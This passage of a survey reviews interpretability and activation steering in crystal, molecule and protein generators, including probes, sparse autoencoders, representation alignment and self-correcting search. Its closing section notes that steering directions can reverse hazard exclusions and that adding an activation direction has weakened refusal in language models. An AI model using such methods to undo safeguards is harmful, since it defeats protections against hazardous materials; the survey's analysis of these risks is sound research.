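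This could help with properties that have few labels, such as the toxicity of inorganic crystals. However, someone would still have to work out what each feature means by looking at the crystals that activate it. Different dictionaries can also fit the same activations equally well, so a good fit does not prove that the network itself uses those features.

Erdogan and Lucic (2025) explain in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* why symmetry makes this worse. If an object produces different activations in each of four orientations, an ordinary SAE may need four features for one concept. A cube has 24 rotations that map it onto itself, and an object in three dimensions can have infinitely many orientations. The dictionary then fills with near-duplicate features, or with mixtures that reconstruct the activations well but don't correspond to any particular concept.

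Their solution is to learn the rotation separately. Let $h(x)$ be the activations for an image $x$, and $h(gx)$ those for the same image after a quarter turn. They fit a matrix $M$ such that

$$h(gx) \approx M\,h(x),$$

and train the SAE to give the same features for every orientation. Applying $M$ twice then represents a half turn, so a single feature can serve all four orientations. In images of simple shapes, matrices of this kind explained at least 97% of the variation in the activations of rotated and flipped images. For photographs of galaxies the figure was about 95%, and for blood cells 88 to 89%.

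Probes fitted to these SAEs' features were more accurate than probes fitted to ordinary SAEs' features, for example at classifying galaxies, even though these SAEs often reconstructed the activations less accurately. In an artificial test where the true features were known, these SAEs also recovered more of those features despite worse reconstruction. Someone who chooses an SAE for a crystal model by reconstruction error alone could therefore pick the less useful one.

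Erdogan and Lucic tested their method only on images and finite sets of rotations and flips. They leave continuous rotations to future work, and crystals in arbitrary orientations would require that extension. Some generators may not need it. The activations that *CrystalREPA* takes from MatterGen do not change when the crystal rotates, so an ordinary SAE on them would not need a separate feature for each orientation.

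### What crystal generators represent about energy

An interatomic potential is trained to predict energies, including those of distorted and unfavourable structures, while a generator is trained mostly on crystals that are already near their lowest energy. *CrystalREPA* tested whether this difference shows up in the models' activations. It fitted linear probes for formation energy to CrystalFlow, a flow model, and DPA-3.1-3M, an interatomic potential, using crystals from MP-20. The probes had much larger errors on CrystalFlow at every layer.

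That comparison exaggerates the problem for other generators. At the second layer, the average error was 0.338 eV per atom for CrystalFlow, but 0.228 for the diffusion model DiffCSP and 0.128 for MatterGen. A potential also has an advantage because it was trained to predict energy. The probing protocol doesn't include an untrained network or a composition-only predictor for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gap, if any, concerns structure.

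The researchers then trained the generators to imitate a potential's activations. In each training step, the generator receives a noisy crystal and a frozen potential (the "teacher") supplies activations for the clean version. A small added network translates the generator's activations into the teacher's format. Let $S_{ij}$ be the similarity between the generator's translated activations for atom $i$ and the teacher's for atom $j$. The alignment loss, in one of its two symmetric halves, is

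$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log\frac{\exp(S_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_j m_{ij}\exp(S_{ij}/\tau)},$$

where $N$ is now the number of atoms in the training batch, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates similar atoms from dissimilar ones. The factor $m_{ij}$ is 0 for two different atoms of the same element and 1 otherwise. For a noisy rock salt crystal, the loss pulls the generator's activations for a sodium atom towards the teacher's activations for that atom in clean rock salt, and pushes them away from the teacher's activations for chlorine. It ignores other sodium atoms, since their activations ought to be similar anyway.

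The researchers add this loss to the ordinary training objective. After training, they discard the teacher and the translating network, so sampling takes no longer than before. Training takes about 1% longer.

The table gives results without and with alignment on MP-20, averaged over ten teachers.

| Generator | Probe error, eV per atom | Metastable | MSUN | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrystalFlow | 0.338 → 0.158 | 41.2% → 50.5% | 17.2% → 19.1% | 73.1% → 65.0% |
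| DiffCSP | 0.228 → 0.100 | 43.2% → 50.9% | 18.8% → 23.4% | 72.0% → 69.3% |
| MatterGen | 0.128 → 0.091 | 57.4% → 62.7% | 25.3% → 27.7% | 64.6% → 61.8% |

Alignment made MatterGen's structures less novel overall, but about 44% of its metastable structures were unique and novel both before and after. The novel structures it lost were therefore mostly more than 0.1 eV per atom above the hull, and few users would want those. For CrystalFlow, this share fell from 42% to 38%, so some of its gain came from structures closer to known ones.

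The benefit for MatterGen almost disappears with more training data. On the full set of about 608,000 structures, alignment with one teacher raised the metastable share from 72.4% to 73.0%, which is within the margin of error, and MSUN from 38.1% to 39.3%. Perhaps a generator trained on enough crystals learns much of this information without a teacher.

The researchers used MatterSim, an interatomic potential, to relax and score the structures behind all of these shares. They ran DFT only for CrystalFlow, on 200 structures from each version. In those calculations, the metastable share rose from 50% to 64%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. MSUN rose from 15% to 22.5% (from 30 structures to 45), which is only borderline evidence of a real increase. The number of structures on the hull did not change.

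### Does the energy information cause the improvement?

Alignment copies everything in the teacher's activations, so the gain could come from information about elements and geometry instead of energy. The researchers tested this by fitting a formation-energy probe to the teacher and deleting its direction. With $u$ as the probe's weights scaled to length 1, each atom's teacher activations $a$ became

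$$a' = a - (a\cdot u)\,u.$$

They then retrained CrystalFlow to imitate what was left. In these shorter training runs, 34.8% of CrystalFlow's structures were metastable without alignment and 47.9% with it. Deleting the energy direction lowered the aligned share to 43.1%, while deleting a random direction lowered it to 47.0%. The energy direction accounts for a little over a third of the gain. This could be an underestimate because, as Steier found with composition, a linear deletion can leave nonlinear traces.

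This is stronger evidence than a probe score, because the researchers changed what CrystalFlow was trained on and its output changed. But the result does not show that an already trained generator uses an energy direction while it samples.

Activations also helped to predict which potentials would make good teachers. Across nine potentials, accuracy on a standard benchmark had almost no correlation with the metastable share (−0.12), while a measure of how clearly a potential's activations distinguish different elements and surroundings had a correlation of 0.87. Nine is a small sample, but the researchers also tested the link by changing one potential's activations. SevenNet-Omni-i12 had the best benchmark score but was a poor teacher, and its activations barely distinguished one atom from another. Rescaling them made the atoms easier to tell apart and raised the metastable share from 45.1%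 to 50.6%.

But ordinary conditioning did nearly as well as alignment. When the researchers fine-tuned MatterGen on energy above hull and requested 0 eV per atom, the share of its structures that were metastable rose from 57.4% to 60.9%, and MSUN rose from 25.3% to 27.2%. Average energy above hull was lower with conditioning (0.119 eV per atom) than with alignment (0.131 eV per atom). However, conditioning reduced the share of structures that passed basic validity checks from 84.7% to 83.0%, while alignment raised it slightly. The researchers did not test the two methods together.

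### What this implies for steering

Steering a generator through a feature works only if the generator represents that feature in a usable form. For a fixed composition, energy above hull and formation energy differ only by a constant, so an error in one is the same error in the other. MatterGen's linear probe has an error of 0.128 eV per atom, which is larger than the 0.1 eV threshold for metastability. A probe with that accuracy could help MatterGen avoid very unstable structures, but could not reliably distinguish a structure on the hull from one just above the threshold. Alignment reduces the error to 0.091 eV per atom, still about the size of the threshold.

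A generator may contain information that a linear probe fails to recover. More than half of MatterGen's MP-20 samples were metastable, so the network must encode a good deal about which atomic arrangements are favourable. It may store this information nonlinearly, in another layer, or in the activations of individual atoms, where averaging would hide it. It may also compute which way to move an atom without representing the energy as a number.

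*CrystalREPA* fitted its probes to noise-free crystals, but a generator spends most of its steps on noisy ones. A direction that tracks energy in finished rock salt could represent something else when the atoms are still scattered and half of them have no assigned element. A probe used for steering would need training and testing at the noise levels where it will be applied.

There is even less evidence about the properties that users request. Band gap can be read from potentials, but none of these four studies looked for band gap, magnetism or toxicity in a generator. MatterGen's base model learned from structures without property labels, so training may not have led it to represent band gap clearly. The fine-tuned versions receive the requested value as an input, so a probe could score well simply by recovering that input. A useful test would have to compare the probe's reading with the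 band gap of the crystal that the model produces.

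## Experiments that steer generation through model internals

*Using Self-Correcting Search to Accelerate Materials Discovery* (Goodfire, 2026) reports that a probe that reads MatterGen's activations can raise the share of crystals with a requested band gap. Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, ran the experiment with Radical AI, a company building automated materials laboratories. Most other work on steering generation through model internals concerns language models, molecules or proteins, so it bears on crystal generators only indirectly.

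### Self-correcting search

The team started from a version of MatterGen fine-tuned to accept band-gap requests and asked for 4 to 6 eV. Ordinary sampling takes one denoising step after another and never checks whether a step helped. Goodfire added a check:

1. MatterGen proposes a denoising step in the usual way.
2. The probe reads the activations and predicts the band gap of the finished crystal.
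3. If the prediction is better than before, the sampler accepts the step.
4. If the prediction is worse, the sampler may still accept the step, but the chance falls as the prediction gets worse.

Accepting some worse steps keeps the search from getting stuck, since a crystal may have to pass through a less promising arrangement to reach a good one. The probe's task is also harder than that of the *CrystalREPA* probes, which are applied to finished crystals, because this probe has to evaluate crystals that are still full of noise.

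Goodfire describes the rule only in words and relates it to the Metropolis algorithms, a standard family of sampling methods. Let $\ell(x)$ be the distance between the predicted band gap and the requested range. A textbook Metropolis rule accepts a move from $x$ to $x'$ with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; e^{-(\ell(x')-\ell(x))/T}\right),$$

where $T$ sets how tolerant the sampler is. Suppose the probe predicts 3.5 eV before a step and 3.2 eV after it, so the distance from the range grows from 0.5 to 0.8 eV. With $T$ = 0.3 eV, the sampler accepts the step 37% of the time. It would always accept a step to 3.7 eV.

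If the proposals alone would sample from $p(x)$, and every move is as likely as its reverse, this rule samples from $p(x)\,e^{-\ell(x)/T}$, another tilted distribution like the targets of guidance and rewards. MatterGen's steps don't meet these conditions exactly, because each step also lowers the noise level.

The search selects which of MatterGen's own proposals to keep and never edits the activations, so it is less likely than direct editing to push the network into states unlike those that occurred in training. But it cannot produce anything MatterGen would never generate.

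### The reported gain

With ordinary guidance, 15% of the generated structures had a band gap in the requested range, and 6.5% were also stable, unique and novel, although a caption in the article gives the share that passes every filter as about 10%. Goodfire gives the relative gain from self-correcting search as about 27% in one place and about 30% in another. Out of 1,000 structures, successes would rise from 65 to between 83 and 85.

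The search improved both targeting and the SUN rate at every guidance strength tested, from 1.0 to 3.0. This is the most encouraging result because the search apparently avoided the loss of variety that comes with stronger guidance.

The article reports no sample size or error bars. If each method had generated 1,000 structures, a difference this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. Detecting such a gain reliably would take roughly 3,000 structures per method. The consistent improvement across guidance strengths makes chance a less likely explanation, if each strength had its own samples.

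The team's measure of success is a larger concern. Goodfire describes the property values as approximate and reports no DFT check of the generated crystals. If the same surrogate model both labeled the probe's training data and scored the generated crystals, the evaluation would count the surrogate's errors as successes.

The usual DFT calculations underestimate band gaps, so calculated gaps of 4 to 6 eV correspond to measured gaps of roughly 6 to 10 eV.

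The two companies that developed the method also reported the result, so a test by an outside group would be especially valuable. Such a test is feasible because MatterGen's weights are public.

### Interpretability or a useful predictor

Self-correcting search steers generation through MatterGen's internals, because it uses activations to help select outputs, but a user could apply it without understanding the network. It doesn't explain how MatterGen produces its outputs, so it isn't mechanistic interpretability in the strict sense. The probe predicts band gap from activations, but nobody has identified what information it relies on or shown that MatterGen uses the same information when it places atoms.

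If the gain is real, the probe must be detecting something about the crystal itself. A probe that only recovered the requested band gap from MatterGen's input would give every proposal in a run the same score, because the request doesn't change during the run.

A probe used to steer generation toward a target band gap might be detecting little more than which elements are present, which already predicts band gap fairly well. Many fluorides have wide gaps, for example, so the probe could improve targeting by favouring steps that label an atom as fluorine. This would still be useful, but a table of elements could provide much of the same improvement without access to the network's internals.

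Goodfire argues that a model's internal representations can be richer than its outputs. For a crystal, they can be richer only in a practical sense, in that they may let a small probe learn to predict the band gap from few examples. The structure determines the band gap, and MatterGen computes its activations from the partly denoised structure, the noise level and the request, so the activations can't add information about the band gap that these inputs lack.

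### A fair test

A fair comparison would give every method the same amount of computation. To score a proposed step, the sampler has to run the network on the result, and it wastes that run if it rejects the step. If it retries every rejected step, a 30% gain disappears once about 23% of its network runs go to rejected steps, because ordinary sampling could use the same computation to generate 30% more crystals. De Lambilly and colleagues' constraint guidance lost its advantage over unguided sampling in this way.

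Goodfire used the same sampling parameters with and without the search but doesn't report how much computation each needed. But if a user runs DFT on every candidate, a higher hit rate means fewer DFT calculations per hit, which may matter far more than the additional sampling.

The test also needs rivals that can separate the possible explanations for a gain.

| Rival to the probe | What it would mean if the probe did better |
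|---|---|
| More samples from ordinary guidance, filtered by a surrogate at the end | Checking during sampling saves work |
| The same search with a predictor that sees only the elements | The probe reads more than composition |
| The same search with a predictor that sees the estimated finished crystal | Activations are a better input than the structure |
| The same search with a probe on an untrained copy of the network | MatterGen's training produced the useful information |

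The third alternative, an external predictor that scores the estimated crystal, matters most for the wider question of whether steering requires access to the model's activations. If the predictor worked as well as the probe, that access would be convenient but unnecessary. The probe is most likely to outperform the predictor early in denoising, when the estimate of the crystal is poor.

The final scores should come from DFT on a random sample of each method's outputs, because choosing only the candidates with the best predicted values would favour whichever method exploits the predictor most. To show that MatterGen itself uses the information the probe detects, researchers would also have to change the activations along the probe's direction and check whether the band gaps of the finished crystals shift as predicted.

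### Language models and knowledge of crystals

Researchers have tried direct changes of this kind in language models that read and write crystal files. In the NeurIPS workshop paper *Latent Crystallographic Microscope*, Gan, Zhu and Wang (2025) used activation patching to look for the layers where knowledge about crystals emerges.

In activation patching, researchers run a model on two versions of an input and copy activations from one run into the other. Suppose one file describes rock salt correctly and another puts the chlorine atom in the wrong place. If copying one layer's activations from the first run into the second makes the model answer as if the second file were correct, that layer carries information the answer depends on. Gan and colleagues designed such tests for atomic coordinates, stability and charge balance.

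They also tested whether adding a "stability vector" to the model's activations during generation produces more stable crystals. This goes further than self-correcting search because it changes the computation instead of selecting among its results. The project's public code repository describes the procedure but gives no success rates, so for now there is more to learn from the design than from the results.

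*Reading and Steering Representations of Materials-Science Mechanisms in an Open-Weight Language Model* (2026) went further in testing what the activations represent, but it studied Google's Gemma, a language model with public weights, which answered questions and generated no crystals. Across 72 prompts, Gemma's activations formed groups that matched physical mechanisms. This initial result was misleading, because a closer check found that the model could have produced the same groups just by comparing the numbers in the prompts.

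The researchers then used pairs of prompts that differed only in the direction of a physical change, such as an increase instead of a decrease. The resulting shift in the activations had the correct direction for 39 of 40 physical laws, while controls based on wording alone were close to chance. Changing the activations raised and lowered the probability of the physically correct answer as intended in all 12 cases tested.

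Twelve successes out of 12 is compatible with a true success rate as low as about three-quarters. The result also concerns only the probability of an answer to a question. A model could correctly represent that stiffness falls as a material becomes more porous, yet be unable to arrange atoms into a stiff crystal. Still, the researchers followed good practice by testing a simpler explanation, which cast doubt on a first one that had looked convincing.

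### Sparse features in models of molecules

Models that generate molecules provide more evidence because software can instantly check whether a molecule is chemically valid. Most of these models write molecules in SMILES, a text notation in which ethanol is CCO.

SMI-TED, an IBM model, compresses a molecule into 768 numbers and can decode them back into text. Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic (2025), in *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 6,144 features on these numbers. In a sample of 10,000 molecules, 2,501 of the features were active. For each active feature, the researchers took up to 100 molecules in which it was active, set the feature to zero and decoded the result. This produced new, valid molecules for 749 of the 2,501 features (30%).

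The 749 features all produced valid changes, but the researchers do not say how many of a feature's molecules had to change for it to be counted, so the features may not all be reliable controls. Features that produced more invalid molecules also changed molecules less consistently.

Changing the 768 original numbers one at a time produced no new valid molecules. But the comparison favours the SAE, because Cohen and colleagues moved each number only to its average, while they switched each SAE feature off. A fairer test would make changes of equal size.

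SAE features outperformed single numbers most clearly for rare chemical groups. The best feature detected nitrates, which occur in about 0.1% of the training molecules, with an F1 score of 1.00, compared with 0.06 for the best single number. For the much more common carbonyl group, the scores were 0.75 and 0.74.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) report much stronger control in *Controllable Molecule Generation via Sparse Representation Editing*. Their method, SpaRE, places a chosen atom or chemical group at a chosen position in a molecule. It succeeded in 98.9% of attempts, compared with 62.6% for the best of 13 other methods.

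To place a carbon atom, SpaRE records the language model's activations when it normally writes carbon, then inserts them just before the model writes the chosen position. The success rate was 0.9% when the activations were inserted at the first layer, 57% at layer 16 and 98.9% at layer 22, the latest tested. An edit that late acts almost directly on the choice of the next symbol, so much of the control may amount to writing the symbol by hand. But the rest of the model still adapts the neighbouring atoms, whereas simply replacing a symbol in the text produced chemically implausible molecules.

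SpaRE also steers properties of the whole molecule. For solubility, Li and colleagues computed the average features of soluble and insoluble molecules and added the difference at every step of generation. This could raise or lower a standard computed proxy for solubility. Layer 10 worked best for solubility, so the best layer for steering depends on the property, as does the best layer for reading a property from an interatomic potential.

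*Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (Varadi, Marosi and Antal, 2025) is the closest of these studies to mechanistic interpretability in the strict sense. It examines how a small language model closes rings when writing SMILES strings. SMILES uses the same digit to mark the two atoms that join to form a ring, so cyclohexane is C1CCCCC1. The model has to track which digits are still unmatched.

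One attention head, a component that relates each symbol to earlier ones, often attended to the correct opening digit. Removing it lowered the share of valid molecules to 80%, compared with 90% after removing a random head. A different head barely attended to the opening digit, yet removing it cut the share to 25%. Someone who read only the activations would probably have wrongly judged the first head more important.

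Varadi and colleagues also found a direction for valence, here meaning how many more bonds an atom can form. A linear probe read valence with 99% accuracy, but the direction gave only weak control over it. Adding the direction to the activations shifted the model towards double and triple bonds over single ones, as expected, but rarely changed which bond the model finally chose.

Adding SAE features to steer whole molecules towards a reference molecule usually made the outputs more similar to one another, but the outputs clearly moved closer to the reference only for some targets. Strong steering could also sharply reduce validity. The researchers call their findings primarily descriptive.

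### Steering a diffusion model of proteins

*FoldSAE* (Szymczak, Zarzecki and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAE features can steer RFdiffusion, a model that designs protein backbones, the chains of atoms that hold a protein together. RFdiffusion resembles a crystal generator more closely than a language model does, because it removes noise from the positions of all parts of a structure at once.

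Researchers first skipped each of RFdiffusion's processing blocks in turn to see what changed. Without one particular block, the model could no longer produce alpha helices, a common spiral shape in proteins. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on that block's activations and used simple classifiers to find features that distinguish helices from strands, the other main shape.

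During generation, a classifier checked each part of the protein chain, and the method steered only the parts that lacked the wanted shape. It multiplied the features linked to that shape by $1+\lambda$ and those linked to its opposite by $1-\lambda$. As $\lambda$ increased, the share of helices rose steadily. Quality stayed close to that of unsteered proteins until $\lambda$ reached about 0.4, after which fewer designs succeeded and some structures collapsed.

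Steering with the same SAE could also change how much of a protein's surface is exposed to water, but over a narrower usable range. Increasing exposure was easier than reducing it, which Szymczak and colleagues attribute to the compact proteins in the training data. One would expect this if steering, like ordinary guidance, is limited by what the model has learned.

*FoldSAE* is good evidence that a diffusion model's internal features can control the shape of what it generates. The main experiments compare steered with unsteered proteins, so they don't establish whether another way of requesting helices would work better. Helices are also local patterns that a program can measure from the finished structure. Their nearest equivalent in a crystal is the number of neighbours around an atom, so the result is weaker evidence about harder targets such as band gap.

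### Concepts built into a crystal generator

In *Composable Crystals*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built a generator around concepts instead of looking for concepts in a finished one. An encoder assigns each atom, together with its nearest neighbours, one of 10,000 learned codes, which the researchers call concepts. Rock salt's smallest cell would have two codes, one for sodium surrounded by chlorine and one for chlorine surrounded by sodium.

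One diffusion model proposes a set of codes, and a second builds a new crystal from it. The researchers also generated many sets of codes with the first model, then trained it further on those that led to valid, stable, unique and novel crystals.

The team then checked 1,000 crystals from each method with DFT. With both models trained on MP-20, 31.1% of the team's crystals were valid, stable, unique and novel, compared with 26.4% of MatterGen's. With a larger training set, the shares were 40.2% and 35.1%. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the improvement comes from novelty. On the larger set, adding the codes to the team's base model raised the share of novel crystals from 62% to 86% but lowered the share of stable ones from 69% to 59%.

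Some of the codes make chemical sense. For example, one code can cover similar arrangements in which platinum and palladium, two chemically related metals, substitute for each other. A classifier given only a crystal's codes identified its space group 67% of the time, although each code describes just one atom's surroundings. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that not all 10,000 concepts are interpretable, and show detailed examples of only a few.

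The experiments also don't test whether a person can use the codes to get what they want. Another neural network chose the codes, and the main measure of success was crystal quality. Part of the gain may come from additional training on successful examples, which resembles reinforcement learning and doesn't require anyone to understand the codes. A better test of control would have a chemist pick a code known to represent a particular arrangement, then count how often the generated crystals contain that arrangement and remain stable.

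Building concepts in has one advantage over finding them later. Every crystal from this generator depends on its codes by design, whereas an SAE feature may describe something the original network doesn't use. A developer could also remove a code from the list so that no request could use it, although the second model might still produce the same arrangement from similar codes.

### The dispute over steering as a means of control

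Sceptics accept that steering works in selected examples but doubt that it is reliable. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) tested the claims of the AI company Anthropic, which had extracted interpretable features from its Claude model and used them to steer it. The paper used Llama 3.1, a language model with public weights, and SAEs that other researchers had trained.

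The basic results held up. One feature responded to mentions of coffee in English, German and Japanese. Strengthening it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee, and weakening it removed coffee from an answer about Swedish breakfasts.

Other features were less reliable. A feature in a later layer labeled "references to coffee" also responded to "coffin", apparently because the words begin with the same letters. When the researchers suppressed this feature in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Another feature, supposedly about exposure to hazards, responded just as strongly to exposure in photography.

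Ronge and colleagues also found that the effect of steering depends heavily on the layer, strength and context. They conclude that safety research should concentrate on predicting and controlling model outputs, with less emphasis on interpreting model internals. Their evidence consists of selected examples, so it can't be used to estimate how common such failures are, but they argue that even a few easily found failures are concerning in safety-critical uses.

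In a much larger experiment, *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often steering succeeds, using 1.4 million steered answers from three small language models across 150 concepts and 50 prompts. An answer counted as a success if it expressed the concept and still answered the prompt coherently. Between 11% and 23% of answers succeeded, depending on the model and the method.

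These rates are averages over a wide range of steering strengths, many of them far too weak or too strong, so a user who tunes the strength would succeed more often. But the best strength varied greatly between concepts. Simple formatting requests, such as writing in capital letters, succeeded less often than requests for a persona or a topic, so how easily a person can describe a concept is a poor guide to how well it can be steered.

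Fan and colleagues also partly answer the sceptics. They compared activations with and without steering over the first few words of an answer and trained a classifier to predict whether the steering would be too weak, successful or too strong. The classifier averaged an F1 score of about 0.7 on concepts absent from its training data. Failures are thus partly predictable, and a user can search for a good strength without generating every answer in full.

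A second reply is that unreliable steering can still be useful if somebody checks the results. This is particularly true of targeting in crystal generators, where a chemist who wants ten candidates can discard the failures, and the worst outcome is usually wasted computation. Self-correcting search suits this use because it can work with a probe that is right only somewhat more often than chance.

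The language-model results may not carry over directly to crystals, because an atom in the wrong place can make a crystal unstable, while a sentence with an odd word is usually still readable. Crystals have clearer criteria for success, though. DFT can show whether steering changed a band gap, whereas the language-model experiments used a language model to score the steered answers.

The main disagreement is about whether steering is meant to raise the hit rate or to provide a guarantee. Supporters need only show that steering through internals beats external methods with the same resources if the aim is a higher hit rate. A guarantee would also require them to rule out failures like the one with the coffin, which no experiment described here has done.

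### Enforcing and undoing exclusions

Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers could make chemistry models safer by finding features linked to toxicity and switching them off. Their data show that this is still far off. On a dataset of 3,742 molecules, a classifier that used SAE features predicted mitochondrial damage no better than one that used the original 768 numbers.

The classifier needed only 19 statistically significant SAE features, compared with 213 of the original numbers. This suggests progress towards a short list of features to remove, though the count is hard to interpret because ordinary significance tests are unreliable when there are more features than molecules, as there were here. The researchers also didn't test whether removing the 19 features makes generated molecules less toxic.

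Switching off a correctly identified feature may not be enough to prevent an unwanted output. In SMI-TED, switching off a feature for fluorine sometimes put a different halogen in its place, much as Llama replaced "coffin" with "casket". A generator steered away from one hazardous arrangement could likewise produce a closely related one. Nonlinear traces of the feature may also remain, as they did when Steier tried to remove composition.

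Excluding elements doesn't require internal steering, because a mask blocks them completely. For toxicity and other hazards that depend on the whole material, a probe could reject suspicious crystals during sampling. Stopping early would take less computation than filtering finished crystals, and a probe might need fewer labelled examples. It would have no evidence of danger beyond what the finished crystal contains, because how hazardous a crystal is doesn't depend on how it was generated.

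A probe could still be useful as a second check alongside an output filter if the two make different mistakes. If both were trained on the same toxicity labels, they might miss the same toxic crystals.

The same methods can work in reverse. *FoldSAE* steers towards or away from a property depending on the sign of one number, and SpaRE can raise or lower solubility. A direction that developers identify in order to avoid a hazard could therefore help someone seek it, as the toxicity penalty did in the MegaSyn experiment. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method could enable the discovery of harmful compounds, but say that no particular consequence needs highlighting.

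Internal steering could also weaken existing safeguards. Fan and colleagues note that earlier researchers changed behaviours in language models, including refusal, by adding a direction to the activations. Crystal generators don't refuse requests, but if one had a built-in tendency to avoid certain materials, the same method might weaken it. This requires access to the activations, which anyone who downloads the weights has but a hosted service can withhold.

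An exclusion that only suppresses a feature is the most vulnerable to steering, because the suppressed knowledge stays in the weights. Leaving compounds out of the training data offers more protection. MatterGen's training data contained no uranium compounds, so its activations probably hold little about uranium chemistry for steering to recover. Fine-tuning could still add that knowledge.
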